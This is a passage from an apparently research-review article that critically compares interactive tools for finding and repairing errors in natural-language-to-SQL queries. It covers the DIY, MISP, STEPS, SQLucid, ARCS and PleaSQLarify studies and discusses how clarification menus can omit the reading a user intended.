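The questionnaire suggests why. Most participants said DIY helped them identify errors, but half said it was not useful for repairing them. A tool that makes errors easier to find can feel helpful without improving the final score if people can't then make or check the correction. For MISP, 16 participants rated it negatively for finding errors and 18 for repairing them. But they could ignore MISP and edit the SQL themselves, and in most cases they did, so a bad dialog wasted their time and frustrated them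 more than it reduced their accuracy.

Participants may still have been right about DIY. The tool may have reduced their effort, which the experiment didn't measure, or improved their accuracy by an amount too small to detect. But their rankings are a poor substitute for counting correct repairs. Studies of newer interfaces have the same limitation when they report only how much people liked the interfaces or how confident they felt.

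### How far to trust the null result

As the first section explained, the experiment could not measure how often people spoil a correct query. It also provides little evidence about whether people notice errors, because Ning and colleagues removed the queries that participants skipped without changing anything, which were less than 10% of the total. Some participants may have given up, but others may have thought a wrong query was fine. Counting every skipped query as a failure would lower the average accuracy from 56% to a little over 50%. But in a case like BRIDGE's list of membership levels, leaving the query alone was arguably the right decision.

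A bigger problem for the comparison is that the researchers counted a repair as hand editing if the participant had a tool such as DIY available but didn't use it. This partly undoes the random assignment, because experienced users ignored DIY and SQLVis far more often than beginners did. If everyone attempted the same number of queries, the usage rates imply that experienced users made about 34% of the repairs counted as hand editing and only 15% of those counted as SQLVis.

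Suppose, with invented numbers, that experienced users fix 80% of queries and everyone else fixes 50%, whatever tool they have. Hand editing would then score about 60% and SQLVis about 55%, even though the diagram had no effect. People probably ignored the tools most often when the mistake was obvious, which would also favour hand editing and could explain part of its speed on easy queries. Comparing people by the tool they were offered, whether or not they used it, would have avoided this bias.

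The experiment was also small. At 5.5 queries per person, participants attempted about 143 queries in each condition, and they used MISP on only about 59 of those assigned to it. Ning and colleagues say that they sampled evenly from the conditions for their tests, so the comparison may rest on as few as 59 repairs per method. By a rough calculation, an experiment of that size would have a four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement only if the tool raised accuracy from 55% to at least about 78%. With all 143 queries, about 71% would be enough. Both estimates are optimistic because they treat repairs by the same person as independent. An improvement of 15 percentage points, like XNLI's, might well have gone undetected. The result makes a very large advantage over hand editing unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

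The tools also differed somewhat from the ones their designers had described. DIY's code was not public, so Ning and colleagues rebuilt its main functions from the paper. They put MISP's code behind their own chat window. They used the original SQLVis software, but Miedema and Fletcher had made it for people writing their own queries, who already know what the query should do. Ning and colleagues' participants worked from questions someone else had written, as had the people who tested MISP four years earlier. The wording of those questions may not be typical. Dörschner, Jäkel and Binnig, who had 80 people ask a database their own questions, point out that benchmark questions tend to sound like SQL because their writers often produce them by paraphrasing queries.

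The three parsers are now several generations old. The longer version of the paper analyses the GPT-4 parser's mistakes, but its repair experiment is the same, with queries from the older three. Of the GPT-4 parser's 304 wrong queries, 280 came from questions that at least one of the others had also got wrong. About 19% of its mistakes needed a change to only one word, roughly the same share as for GAZP, the weakest parser. Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, but Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues report in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* that the models still write SQL that runs without errors but misses what the user meant. Today's users probably meet fewer mistakes than these participants did, but have less warning of them.

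Ning and colleagues also didn't report accuracy by experience with SQL, the comparison that matters most to the shop manager. They reported it by type of error and by difficulty. Seventeen of their 26 participants could at least follow the syntax, so hand editing was a realistic option for them. It is hardly an option for someone who can't read SQL. Even an imperfect tool could make a large difference to that person, and an average over all 26 participants could easily hide it.

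## Correcting a query by editing its explanation in STEPS and SQLucid

A manager who can't read SQL can't edit it by hand, and a drop-down menu can't add a clause that the parser left out. Another approach is to translate the query into English, let the user comment on or rewrite this explanation, and translate the correction back into SQL.

### Commenting on an explanation

*NL-EDIT* (Elgohary, Meek and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that displays an answer with a step-by-step explanation of the query behind it. The user types what is wrong, and a trained model converts the comment into a list of items to add to or remove from each clause of the query. Ordinary code then applies the list. For the shop manager's wrong query, which filtered on `state`, the comment might be "use the city, not the state", and the list would remove the condition on `state` and add one on `city`. NL-EDIT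 ignores the values in filters, so it would not fill in "New York".

The model learned from comments that Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah collected for *Speak to your Parser* (2020) from ten crowd workers who did not know SQL. The workers read explanations built from 57 hand-written templates and first decided whether each query was right. They accepted 96.4% of the 427 correct queries, which suggests that f, the chance of spoiling a right answer, was no higher than about 0.04. The published figures imply that they also accepted only about a dozen of some 4,700 wrong queries. However, almost nine in ten queries were wrong, which gave the workers good reason to look for mistakes, and the researchers dropped careless workers and redid their share. The workers had more trouble stating the correction than spotting the error. In a sample of 200 comments, 81.5% fully described the fix.

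NL-EDIT fully corrected 41.2% of the wrong queries after one comment. A version trained without the comments still corrected 19.8% because it had learned the parser's typical mistakes, so the comments account for only about half of NL-EDIT's success.

The headline result, a gain of 20 percentage points, applies to the weakest of four parsers:

| Parser | Accuracy alone | After one comment | Gain in points |
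|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Struct | 41.3% | 61.6% | 20.3 |
| EditSQL | 57.6% | 66.6% | 8.9 |
| TaBERT | 65.2% | 71.1% | 5.9 |
| RAT-SQL | 69.7% | 74.0% | 4.3 |

NL-EDIT was trained on Seq2Struct's mistakes, which may explain part of the drop. Elgohary and colleagues suspect the main reason is that better parsers fail mostly on complex queries, where errors are harder to locate. The gains also assume that users leave every correct query unchanged, since the researchers collected comments only on wrong ones. If users broke correct queries as often as the crowd workers wrongly flagged them, RAT-SQL would lose about 2.5 of the 4.3 points it gained.

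A free-text comment can also cause side effects. NL-EDIT left 16.9% of the queries with more errors than before. In one example, the question asked for the city and country of Alton airport, but the query looked for an airport called Alton in the USA. When the user asked NL-EDIT to remove the condition on the country, it also removed the condition on the airport's name, so the new query would have listed every airport in the table.

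### Editing one sentence at a time

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* that interpreting a free-form comment can be as hard as interpreting the original question. The model has to work out both where the error is and what should replace it. In their system, STEPS, the user directly edits the incorrect sentence in the query's explanation, which shows the model where the error is.

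STEPS splits the query into clauses, puts them in the order in which a database executes them, and translates each one with fixed rules. `WHERE` becomes "Keep the records where", `=` becomes "is", and `SUM` becomes "the sum value of". The manager's query would come out roughly like this:

1. In table orders.
2. Keep the records where the state is NY and the order date is between 2026-01-01 and 2026-03-31.
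3. Return the sum value of the amount.

The manager can change "the state is NY" to "the city is New York", or add and delete whole sentences. STEPS handles the simplest edits by rule. If the user has only swapped one column, table or value for another, STEPS makes the same swap in the SQL. It also has rules for adding or removing a column in the results. For more complicated edits, a trained model translates the edited sentence into a new clause without rewriting the other clauses.

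STEPS then merges the new clause into the query. If the clause uses a table that the query doesn't include, STEPS adds a join. It combines separate filters into one, and if it finds two sorting or grouping clauses, it keeps only the first. That last rule could discard a sort order the user has just added.

The translation model produced exactly the right clause for 90.6% of test sentences. These sentences came from the STEPS rules and a paraphrasing program, so the figure doesn't measure how well the model handles what people type. Accuracy was only 92.2% even on the rules' own wording. One sentence asked for categories in which the total cost of therapy exceeded 1,000, and the model wrote a `WHERE` clause instead of a `HAVING` clause. `WHERE` filters individual rows and `HAVING` filters groups, so the model's clause would not have tested the totals.

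The training data also contain a mistake. To vary the wording, Tian and colleagues listed "no less than" as a synonym for "greater than", although "no less than 5" should include 5. A user who types "no less than 5" may therefore get a filter that excludes 5. The next explanation would then read "greater than 5", so the user would have a chance to notice the error.

### The flight example and intermediate results

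SQLucid, from largely the same team, uses the explanation rules and translation model from STEPS and adds two ways to connect the explanation to the data. Pointing at a table or column name in the explanation highlights it in the database, and clicking on a step shows the query's intermediate result after that step.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SQLucid*, illustrate the process with an invented user called Alice. For the first quarter of 2022, she asks which airport had the most flights to whichever destination was most popular. SQLucid writes a query in two parts. The first finds the most popular destination, and the second finds the airport with the most flights there. When Alice reads the explanation of the first part, she discovers that the parser took "first quarter" to mean January and ignored the year. She edits one sentence and adds another:

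| Step in the first part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Month | Keep the records where the month is January | Keep the records where the month is between January and March |
| Year | No such step | Keep only records from 2022 |

SQLucid translates the two sentences, merges them into the query and displays a new explanation and answer. Alice checks both and is satisfied. But the second part of her query still has no dates, so it counts flights to that destination in all months and years. If she wanted the airport with the most flights during that quarter, the answer may still be wrong. Every sentence in the explanation is accurate, but a missing step is easy to overlook.

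The corrected sentence could hide another mistake. If the database stores months as words, a filter for values between "January" and "March" would keep January, June, July and March and drop February, because SQL compares words alphabetically. The sentence would still read as Alice intended, but the intermediate result would contain flights from July.

SQLucid produces an intermediate result by combining the chosen step with all earlier ones, filling in whatever the SQL still needs, and running this temporary query. In the manager's case, clicking step 2 would list orders 1, 2 and 3, including the one from Buffalo. DIY's small sample of the data confused people when it lacked relevant rows, so SQLucid uses the full database.

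With thousands of orders, the manager might still never scroll as far as Buffalo. *I-Rex* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a debugging tool for people who write SQL. The user selects a suspicious row in the final answer, and I-Rex highlights the rows that contributed to it at every stage. It computes only the rows on the visible page, because printing one complete intermediate table can take an hour even on a moderately large database. More than 100 students in a database course tested I-Rex, and Hu and colleagues report that it made their debugging significantly more efficient.

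### What the rules guarantee

STEPS and SQLucid use fixed rules to generate the explanation from the query, so the explanation can't describe a different query. If the query filters on `state`, the explanation will mention the state, even if the user asked about a city. The explanation is therefore faithful, meaning that it describes what produced the output. A language model's chain of thought isn't guaranteed to be faithful, as a later section explains.

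The guarantee covers only what the sentences mention, and the rules leave some things out. STEPS translates `JOIN` as "and table" and omits the columns that link the two tables, so a query that matched orders to the wrong stores would have the same explanation as a correct one. Even when a sentence is complete, someone who doesn't know the data may miss an error. While working through a set of test tasks, the SQLucid paper's first author looked for people whose citizenship was "French" in a database that recorded it as "France".

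The translation from the edited sentence back to SQL is not guaranteed to be correct, because a trained model does most of it. However, the system then explains the new query using the same fixed rules, so if the model mistranslates an edit, the new explanation will usually differ from what the user typed. Users who reread the explanation can therefore check their correction, a check that Ning and colleagues' participants lacked.

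A language model could write more natural explanations, but they might not match the query. *Evaluating SQL Understanding in Large Language Models* (2024) gives several examples. In one, GPT-4 explained a query that returned the names and locations of stadiums that had held concerts in two particular years, but didn't mention that the query returned names and locations. These are selected failures of older models, so they don't show how often current ones make such mistakes. But correctly written rules prevent mismatches, while even a very accurate model would only make them unlikely.

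Some later software gives up part of this guarantee for better prose. *Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (2025) describes a tool that reuses the STEPS rules but has a language model reword their output. The model also writes the explanation from scratch when the rules don't cover a query. In one example, the condition `salary > 50000` becomes a salary "exceeding $50,000", which adds a dollar sign that is probably right but isn't in the query.

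### Results with simulated and real users

Tian and colleagues first tested STEPS with a simulated user that compared every clause with the reference query. The simulated user deleted the sentences for unwanted clauses and supplied paraphrased explanations of the correct ones. These edits raised the accuracy of the parser EditSQL on Spider from 57.6% to 97.9%. Tian and colleagues compare this with 64.4% for MISP, 64.7% for DIY and 66.6% for NL-EDIT.

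The comparison with NL-EDIT is particularly lopsided. NL-EDIT reached 66.6% with one comment per query, typed by real people, while the simulated user for STEPS could copy from the answer and correct as many clauses as necessary. The 97.9% shows that STEPS can express almost any correction these queries needed and that its translation back to SQL rarely fails when the wording is right. It doesn't show whether people would notice the errors.

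Real users did worse, but they still did best with STEPS. Twenty-four people, ten of whom had never used SQL, had ten minutes with each of three tools to work through eight Spider questions. They completed an average of 6.7 tasks with STEPS (86% correct), 5.4 with DIY (68%) and 3.0 with MISP (57%).

The first SQLucid study followed almost the same procedure with 30 people, half of whom had never used SQL. The last row of this table is a calculation from the published averages:

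| Measure | MISP | DIY | SQLucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser's first query already right | 51% | 48% | 48% |
| Tasks completed, out of 8 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Completed tasks that were correct | 56% | 67% | 85% |
| Correct tasks as a share of all 8 | 20% | 43% | 70% |

All three tools used the same parser and had a similar visual design, so neither the parser nor the design explains SQLucid's lead. But MISP users had to judge whether raw SQL was correct, which put those who couldn't read SQL at a disadvantage.

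Participants using SQLucid rated their confidence in the final queries at 6.4 out of 7, although 15% of the queries they completed were wrong. But they seem to have rarely made a correct query wrong, since the paper reports that they didn't edit the explanation when SQLucid's first query was right.

The STEPS and SQLucid studies may not be fully independent. The average numbers of tasks completed with MISP and DIY are the same in both papers, as is the average session length of 79 minutes, and in each paper participant 12 makes a very similar remark about learning SQL. It is safer to treat the two studies as one body of evidence.

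In the second SQLucid study, eight new participants used the full system and three versions with features removed:

| Version | Tasks completed, out of 8 | Completed tasks that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Editable explanation only | 4.9 | 81.6% |
| With highlighting | 5.5 | 83.1% |
| With intermediate results | 5.9 | 83.5% |
| With both | 6.4 | 84.3% |

The measured benefit of the extra features was mainly speed. Accuracy was only 2.7 points higher with the full version than with the simplest one, a difference of roughly one task out of the 40 to 50 or so completed with each version. All 30 people in the first study, however, agreed that intermediate results helped them understand the query and check whether it was right. The features may have improved accuracy more than was measured, since eight people are too few to detect a moderate improvement.

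Every version in this study included the editable sentences, so the study can't show how much they contribute. The simplest version's 81.6%, compared with DIY's 67% in the first study, suggests that the sentences account for much of the improvement, but the two figures come from different groups of people.

### Why the results look better than those of Ning and colleagues

About half of SQLucid's first queries were already right, whereas Ning and colleagues' participants started only with wrong queries and repaired 56% of them. SQLucid's 85% is therefore not directly comparable with that figure. If SQLucid's users broke none of the correct queries, the published averages imply that they fixed somewhere between 60% and 70% of the wrong ones, depending on whether skipped tasks count as failures. This is still better than 56%, but the gap is much smaller.

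Hand editing explains much of the rest. Ning and colleagues let all participants edit the SQL directly, and those using DIY repaired 56% of the queries. The STEPS study prohibited editing the SQL, and the SQLucid study had no condition that tested it. By the same rough calculation, people using DIY in the SQLucid study fixed at most a little over a third of the wrong queries. That group included more people who had never used SQL, and they had a ten-minute limit, but the difference still suggests that hand editing, rather than DIY's menus, produced many of the repairs in Ning and colleagues' experiment. SQLucid clearly beat two tools that were weak without hand editing, but none of these studies compared it with hand editing.

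The tasks differed too. Ning and colleagues gave people finished queries to repair, while SQLucid's participants read a description, typed their own question and could rephrase it if the result looked wrong. Ning and colleagues attributed the more encouraging results of earlier studies to easier data, but that explanation is less convincing for SQLucid. It used SmBop, one of the parsers whose mistakes Ning and colleagues had collected, and a quarter of its tasks came from Spider's "extra hard" category, which their study had left out.

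Counting only completed tasks also raises SQLucid's score, from 70% to 85%. But it understates SQLucid's lead over DIY and MISP, whose scores rise even more because people ran out of time or gave up more often with those tools.

Finally, the people who designed STEPS and SQLucid also ran the studies, chose the tasks and built the versions of DIY and MISP used for comparison. Several of them had worked on Ning and colleagues' experiment and designed the new systems to fix the problems it had revealed. This is a sensible way to develop a tool, but it gives designers many chances to favour their own system unintentionally. In the STEPS study, for instance, the tutorial video lasted six minutes for STEPS, three for MISP and two for DIY, because STEPS had more features to explain.

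The missing comparison with manual work matters a lot for people who know SQL. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, 20 such people answered questions either by writing SQL themselves or by using a commercial tool that generated queries with GPT-4o and let them edit the results. Those with the tool took 31% less time per question but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own SQL. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and the tool lacked SQLucid's editable explanations. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a fast repair interface is better than working directly in SQL.

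The shop manager doesn't have that alternative, so SQLucid's lead over DIY is more relevant to her. Participants who had never used SQL completed an average of 5.4 of the eight tasks correctly with SQLucid and 3.3 with DIY. The five experts averaged 5.9 with SQLucid.

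## Answer choices and sliders generated by a language model

With SQLucid, users have to read the whole explanation to find the sentence that is wrong. A menu next to an ambiguous word takes less effort, but hand-built menus and sliders such as those in DataTone and Eviza cover only the ambiguities that their rules can detect. A language model can write menus and sliders for almost any question, but it can leave out the interpretation the user had in mind, and a user given a tidy list of choices may not notice.

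### How ARCS turns a question into choices

*ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called structured disambiguation and the test collection built for it, also named ARCS. A language model reads the question and the database schema and lists the points of ambiguity. If a phrase has a finite number of readings, the model writes a multiple-choice question. If the phrase could stand for any numeric threshold, as "large" could, the model creates a slider, and the user also chooses between "more than" and "at least". The user can reject any question that seems mistaken. The model then writes SQL for the chosen combination of answers.

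Suppose the shop manager asks "how many large orders came from New York?" She would see a menu offering the city or the state and a slider for the size of the order. If she chose the city and "at least", the query would be:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM orders
WHERE city = 'New York'
  AND amount >= :minimum;
```

The slider supplies the value of `:minimum`. At 250, the query counts two orders in the example table. With "more than" instead of "at least", it would count only one.

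Moving the slider changes only one number, so this correction is as precise as it was in Eviza. The menu is less predictable than DataTone's, because DataTone swapped one item in a finished query, whereas here the model writes a separate query for each combination of choices. Switching from city to state could therefore also change another part of the query. Hu, Feng and colleagues suggest generating the queries for all combinations in advance. That would make switching faster, but it wouldn't guarantee that the queries differ only where they should.

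One of their test questions shows how much a short request can leave open. It asks for "the total revenue for each nation in 1995":

| Phrase | What the user has to settle | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| total revenue | before or after discounts | 2 |
| total revenue | with or without returned items | 2 |
| for each nation | the customer's or the supplier's nation | 2 |
| in 1995 | which of several dates, such as the order date | 4 |

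The four menus contain ten entries in total and cover 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 possible queries. An earlier method by Saparina and Lapata wrote out each complete interpretation as a sentence, which would have given the user 32 sentences to compare.

### Results on 311 tasks

The ARCS collection contains 101 ambiguous questions about six databases, averaging 1,205 columns each. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, and the researchers selected realistic ones and worked out every valid reading and its SQL. They then made 311 tasks by varying which reading the user intended. (The paper once gives the total as 331, but its percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks only if the total is 311.) A second language model played the user. The researchers gave it the intended reading and told it to choose nothing if no option was right.

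Hu, Feng and colleagues tested 23 models, including these:

| Model | Found every ambiguity point and reading | Found all of them and added no others | Accuracy when given the correct disambiguation | Accuracy end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.8% | 9.3% | 74.6% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5 | 59.2% | 0.0% | 67.5% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.4% | 13.8% | 65.3% | 44.1% |
| o4-mini | 30.6% | 6.4% | 62.1% | 42.4% |
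| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.5% | 8.0% | 67.9% | 38.6% |

GPT-6 Sol wrote the best SQL when given the correct disambiguation, but GPT-5, an older model, found more of the possible interpretations and ranked higher overall. Much of GPT-5's advantage seems to come from longer reasoning, since it found every interpretation in only 30.2% of tasks when its reasoning was set to the minimum.

Whenever GPT-5 found all the ambiguity points and readings, it also added at least one that was unnecessary. This lowered its test results only slightly because a simulated user doesn't get tired or click at random. A person would have to answer or reject the extra questions and might start to skim them.

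Models asked some of the unnecessary questions because they treated a clear phrase as ambiguous. In a database of GitHub activity, "created pull requests" means requests that someone opened, but a model asked whether to count only those. They asked others because they didn't look at the data. One model treated "year" as an open-ended choice although the database covered only 2022 and 2023. Models also listed the same period twice in different words.

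A model could answer correctly even when its list of readings was incomplete. GPT-6 Sol found every reading in 127 tasks but answered 161 correctly. If it made similar lists in both parts of the test, it answered at least 34 tasks correctly with an incomplete list. A missing reading doesn't matter if the user intended one of the others, and a model can also guess correctly without asking. The scoring also allowed extra columns, so a model that showed revenue both before and after discounts got full credit without asking which one the user wanted.

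When models failed, the two most common results were a query that correctly answered a different reading of the question and a query that matched none of the valid readings. Neither necessarily looks like an error to the user.

### Less typing, similar accuracy

Hu, Feng and colleagues also compared the choices and sliders with an ordinary conversation, in which the model asked one clarification question at a time and the user replied in words. All versions used o4-mini:

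| Method | Accuracy | User effort |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, one question allowed | 31.5% | 20 |
| Conversation, up to three questions | 39.6% | 27 |
| Conversation, no limit | 43.7% | 34 |
| List of complete readings | 28.9% | 39 |
| Separate choices and sliders | 42.4% | 18 |

Unlimited conversation and the choices and sliders differed by four tasks out of 311, so the two methods were about equally accurate, but the choices and sliders required roughly half the effort. The list of complete readings did about as well as the others when a question had one point of ambiguity, but fell behind when it had several.

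The effort score adds up the tokens, or pieces of words, that the simulated user wrote, plus a tenth of the tokens it read. Picking an option requires almost no writing, so a menu scores well almost by definition. The score also calls for some caution because it doesn't include the time a person might need to work out whether "in 1995" refers to the order date or the delivery date.

A small study with real people supports the claim about effort. Eight people who regularly analyse tables asked three questions with each interface, including one of their own. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated effort at 3.50 for conversation and 2.63 for choices and sliders, and frustration at 2.88 and 2.00. They also found that the choices showed more clearly how the system had interpreted their questions. Their confidence in the results was nearly the same for both, at 5.25 and 5.38.

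The study didn't measure whether the answers were right, and Ning and colleagues' results for DIY showed that users' preferences are weak evidence about accuracy.

### Choosing the question that divides the readings best

The ARCS panel presents all its questions together. Another approach is to ask one question at a time, choosing each so that its answer removes as much uncertainty as possible. MISP asked about any choice whose probability fell below a threshold, which can waste questions on details that hardly affect the result. Expected information gain estimates how much uncertainty an answer would remove, and it can be calculated before the user is asked.

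The calculation starts with entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the possible readings have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then:

**H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)**

For n equally likely readings this is simply log₂ n, so eight readings give 3 bits. The expected gain from a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, with each answer weighted by its probability:

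**expected information gain = H(now) − sum of [P(answer) × H(after that answer)]**

Take eight equally likely readings and three possible yes-or-no questions:

| How the question divides the readings | Average entropy afterwards | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 2.00 bits | 1.00 bit |
| 2 and 6 | 2.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1 and 7 | 2.46 bits | 0.54 bits |

In the last row, the answer has a one-in-eight chance of identifying the right reading and a seven-in-eight chance of leaving seven readings. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore (1/8 × 0) + (7/8 × log₂ 7) = 2.46 bits. Asking questions that split the remaining readings evenly identifies the right one after three questions. Asking about one reading at a time takes up to seven questions, and about 4.4 on average.

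Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, tested the idea on 290 questions for which their model gave no candidate query a much higher probability than the others. The system narrowed down the candidates using simulated answers based on the reference query. Accuracy was 76.6% when the system chose its clarifying questions by expected information gain and about 70% when it chose them at random. The order matters because the system can stop as soon as one candidate becomes probable enough. The result is only weak evidence of how the method would work with people, who sometimes misunderstand a question or answer it wrongly.

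### PleaSQLarify

*PleaSQLarify* applies the same principle but first groups queries that do the same thing. Two queries can look different and still return the same answer, in which case asking the user to choose between them is pointless. Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2026), in *PleaSQLarify*, describe the following procedure:

1. Ask a language model for SQL 50 times, with enough randomness that the queries vary.
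2. Run the queries on a test database and group those with similar results.
3. Find the parts of the SQL that are typical of each group, such as a certain column or filter.
4. Ask the user the yes-or-no question about these parts that has the highest expected information gain.
5. Remove the queries that conflict with the answer, regroup the rest and repeat.

With a simulated user who always answered correctly, this usually took three to five questions to reach a set of queries with nearly identical results. The versions without grouping needed more questions.

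The grouping depends on the data. Without the Buffalo order, the shop manager's `city` and `state` queries return the same total, so the software would not ask which she meant. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that two queries are equivalent only if they return the same result on every possible database.

The interface shows each query as a small shape on a map and places queries with similar results close together. Users can answer the suggested questions, pick individual clauses or select an area of the map. It is mainly a research tool for people who can read SQL.

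Twelve computer science students and professionals used it on five ambiguous questions about films. Before looking at the candidate queries, each participant described a plausible meaning of the question. They then searched the candidates for the query that matched their description. They completed 84.4% of the steps, counting partial solutions.

Four participants said they hadn't realised a question was ambiguous until they saw the alternatives on the map, and one wondered for the first time whether "lasting two hours" meant exactly two hours or longer. Five found a query they preferred to the one they had originally wanted.

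But seven of the 12 participants could not find their own reading among the candidates in at least one task. When prompted to consider the alternatives, they chose a different query that they found satisfactory. Some had probably learned that another reading suited them better, while others may have accepted what was available. One participant repeatedly wanted to see all the columns, which the candidates rarely offered, and another felt they were "validating more, rather than being in control".

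### How a missing reading becomes a confident answer

Every method in this section selects from candidates a model has produced. If the intended reading isn't among them, the questions still narrow the list to a single answer.

An example from Qiu and colleagues makes this easy to follow. The request is "List employees who joined after 2020 in sales." Their worked example has four candidates, whose initial probabilities are in the last column:

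| Candidate | Joined | Columns | Department | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | after 1 January 2020 | all | sales | 0.4 |
| B | after 1 January 2020 | ID and name | sales | 0.2 |
| C | from 1 January 2021 | all | sales | 0.2 |
| D | from 1 January 2021 | ID and name | sales or marketing | 0.2 |

Asking whether to include marketing has an expected gain of 0.722 bits. Asking about the date is better, with a gain of 0.971 bits, because it divides the probability more evenly.

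Now suppose the user wants everyone with "sales" in their job title, whichever department they work in. Qiu and colleagues mention this reading earlier in the same paper, but none of the four candidates includes it. The user truthfully answers that "after 2020" means from 2021, which leaves C and D, and that they want all columns, which leaves C.

After each answer, the system rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Candidate C therefore rises from 0.2 to 1, and the entropy falls to zero. The software now treats C as certain, but C retrieves the wrong employees. The calculation assumes that one of the candidates is right and measures only the uncertainty about which one. A designer could reserve some probability for a reading outside the list, which would at least prevent the software from reaching complete certainty.

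DataTone and MISP could also fail to offer the right option, but they took their options from the schema or a parser's ranked choices and displayed them according to fixed rules. A language model selects which phrases to treat as ambiguous and writes the options in fluent English, so the list can look complete even when it omits the most important distinction.

The options can also come from general knowledge rather than the database. *AmbiSQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes an Alibaba system of the same name, includes an example question about drivers born after the Vietnam War. The paper shows a menu of dates for the end of the war, including 29 March 1973 and 30 April 1975. No one can use a schema to confirm that the menu contains every date a user might reasonably mean.

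Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, found that neither repeated sampling nor different prompts recovered the full range of readings. On their Ambrosia collection, a model with 235 billion parameters listed all valid readings for 18.3% of ambiguous questions when prompted to do so. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained with a reward for finding them all, did so for 74.1%, which still leaves about a quarter of the lists incomplete. On a collection it had not been trained on, the smaller model listed all valid readings for 49.1% of ambiguous questions, compared with 38.2% for the larger model.

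Human experts miss readings too. The ARCS researchers spent about two and a half hours on each question, and after their first round of work, more than 60% of the questions still contained errors, including missing ambiguity points and readings. A manager who glances at a menu for a few seconds is unlikely to spot gaps more reliably, but she only needs to notice whether her own reading is there.

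### What could reveal the omission

The simplest remedy is a text box where users can type their own answer. Each multiple-choice question in AmbiSQL offers this under "Others", along with an "Abstain" option for skipping questions that don't apply. Users can also add conditions in a separate field, such as that the drivers must be German. AmbiSQL then checks the revised question for new ambiguities before it generates any SQL. Ding and colleagues present this as a demonstration with 40 prepared questions and don't report how often people use the text box or whether it improves their answers.

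ARCS lets users reject a question that the model shouldn't have asked. This removes the question but doesn't add the missing reading. If the shop manager's menu offered only New York State and New York County, she would signal by rejecting it that something was wrong, but not that she meant the city.

A system can also ask an open question. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), on answering questions from documents, bases this choice on the number of options. With two or three, the system lists each with a short answer or description. With about four to eight, it lists them without answers or descriptions, and with more, it asks the user what they mean. An open question can't omit the right answer, but the user no longer has a menu to remind them of the options.

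Survey research suggests that people underuse an "other" option. Pew Research Center's guidance on survey design describes a poll after the 2008 US presidential election that asked which issue had mattered most to voters. Some people were given a list of five answers, including the economy, but could also volunteer an answer that wasn't listed. Of this group, 58% chose the economy, compared with only 35% of those who had to answer in their own words. The survey software company QuestionPro reports that only 8% of the people with the list chose "other".

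A list can also hide gaps from people who are judging whether something is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams of reasons why a car might fail to start, including a branch for "all other problems". The participants were "quite insensitive" to what the diagrams left out. Recognising one's own intention is easier than estimating the causes of a breakdown, so the shop manager may do better than they did. But if she has never thought about the difference between order dates and delivery dates, she has no clear intention to compare with the menu.

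Users may also catch the mistake when they see the result. ARCS displays the SQL and a table of results as soon as the user makes a choice, and participants in its small study said that these previews helped them decide. PleaSQLarify also lets people compare the outputs of different candidates. Checking results works best when the omission is visible, as with a missing column, but the manager who sees 650 instead of 500 still has no obvious reason to object.

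Answering clarification questions may also make people check the result less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people who used a chatbot for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half of them first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences. Every participant then received one correct recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement. In one case, the recommended lock matched the user's preference for installing it themselves but would take two weeks to arrive, although the instructions required installation within one week.

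| Measure | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, though their general trust in the chatbot was about the same. They were also more likely to miss errors in the parts they had discussed, accepting 60% of the faulty answers when the mistake concerned a topic the chatbot had asked about and 43% when it concerned another topic.

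In the accuracy formula from the first section, the questions appear to lower both d, the chance of noticing an error, and f, the chance of changing something that was right. Lowering f is useful, and the questions also give the system information that can improve its first answer. Whether the user gains overall depends on how many errors the questions prevent. In this experiment they prevented none, because the researchers had planted the errors in advance.

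The experiment is still only indirect evidence about missing menu options. A missing interpretation of "sales" could be harder to spot than the experiment's mistakes, which broke written requirements that participants could reread beside the answer, because the user's requirement may exist only in their head. The answers also reflected the participants' own choices, so Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether people relaxed because the chatbot had asked or because the recommendation suited them.

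In the PleaSQLarify study, participants stated their own reading before they saw any candidates. This gave them something to compare the list with, and seven of them found that their reading wasn't on it. A product could use the same step as a simple safeguard, asking the manager to describe the answer she expects in a few words before showing her the menu. Chan and colleagues used this step to set up their tasks and didn't compare it with showing the candidates immediately, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. Users would also have to do some of the typing that menus save them.

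## Repairing SQL in conversation with a general chatbot

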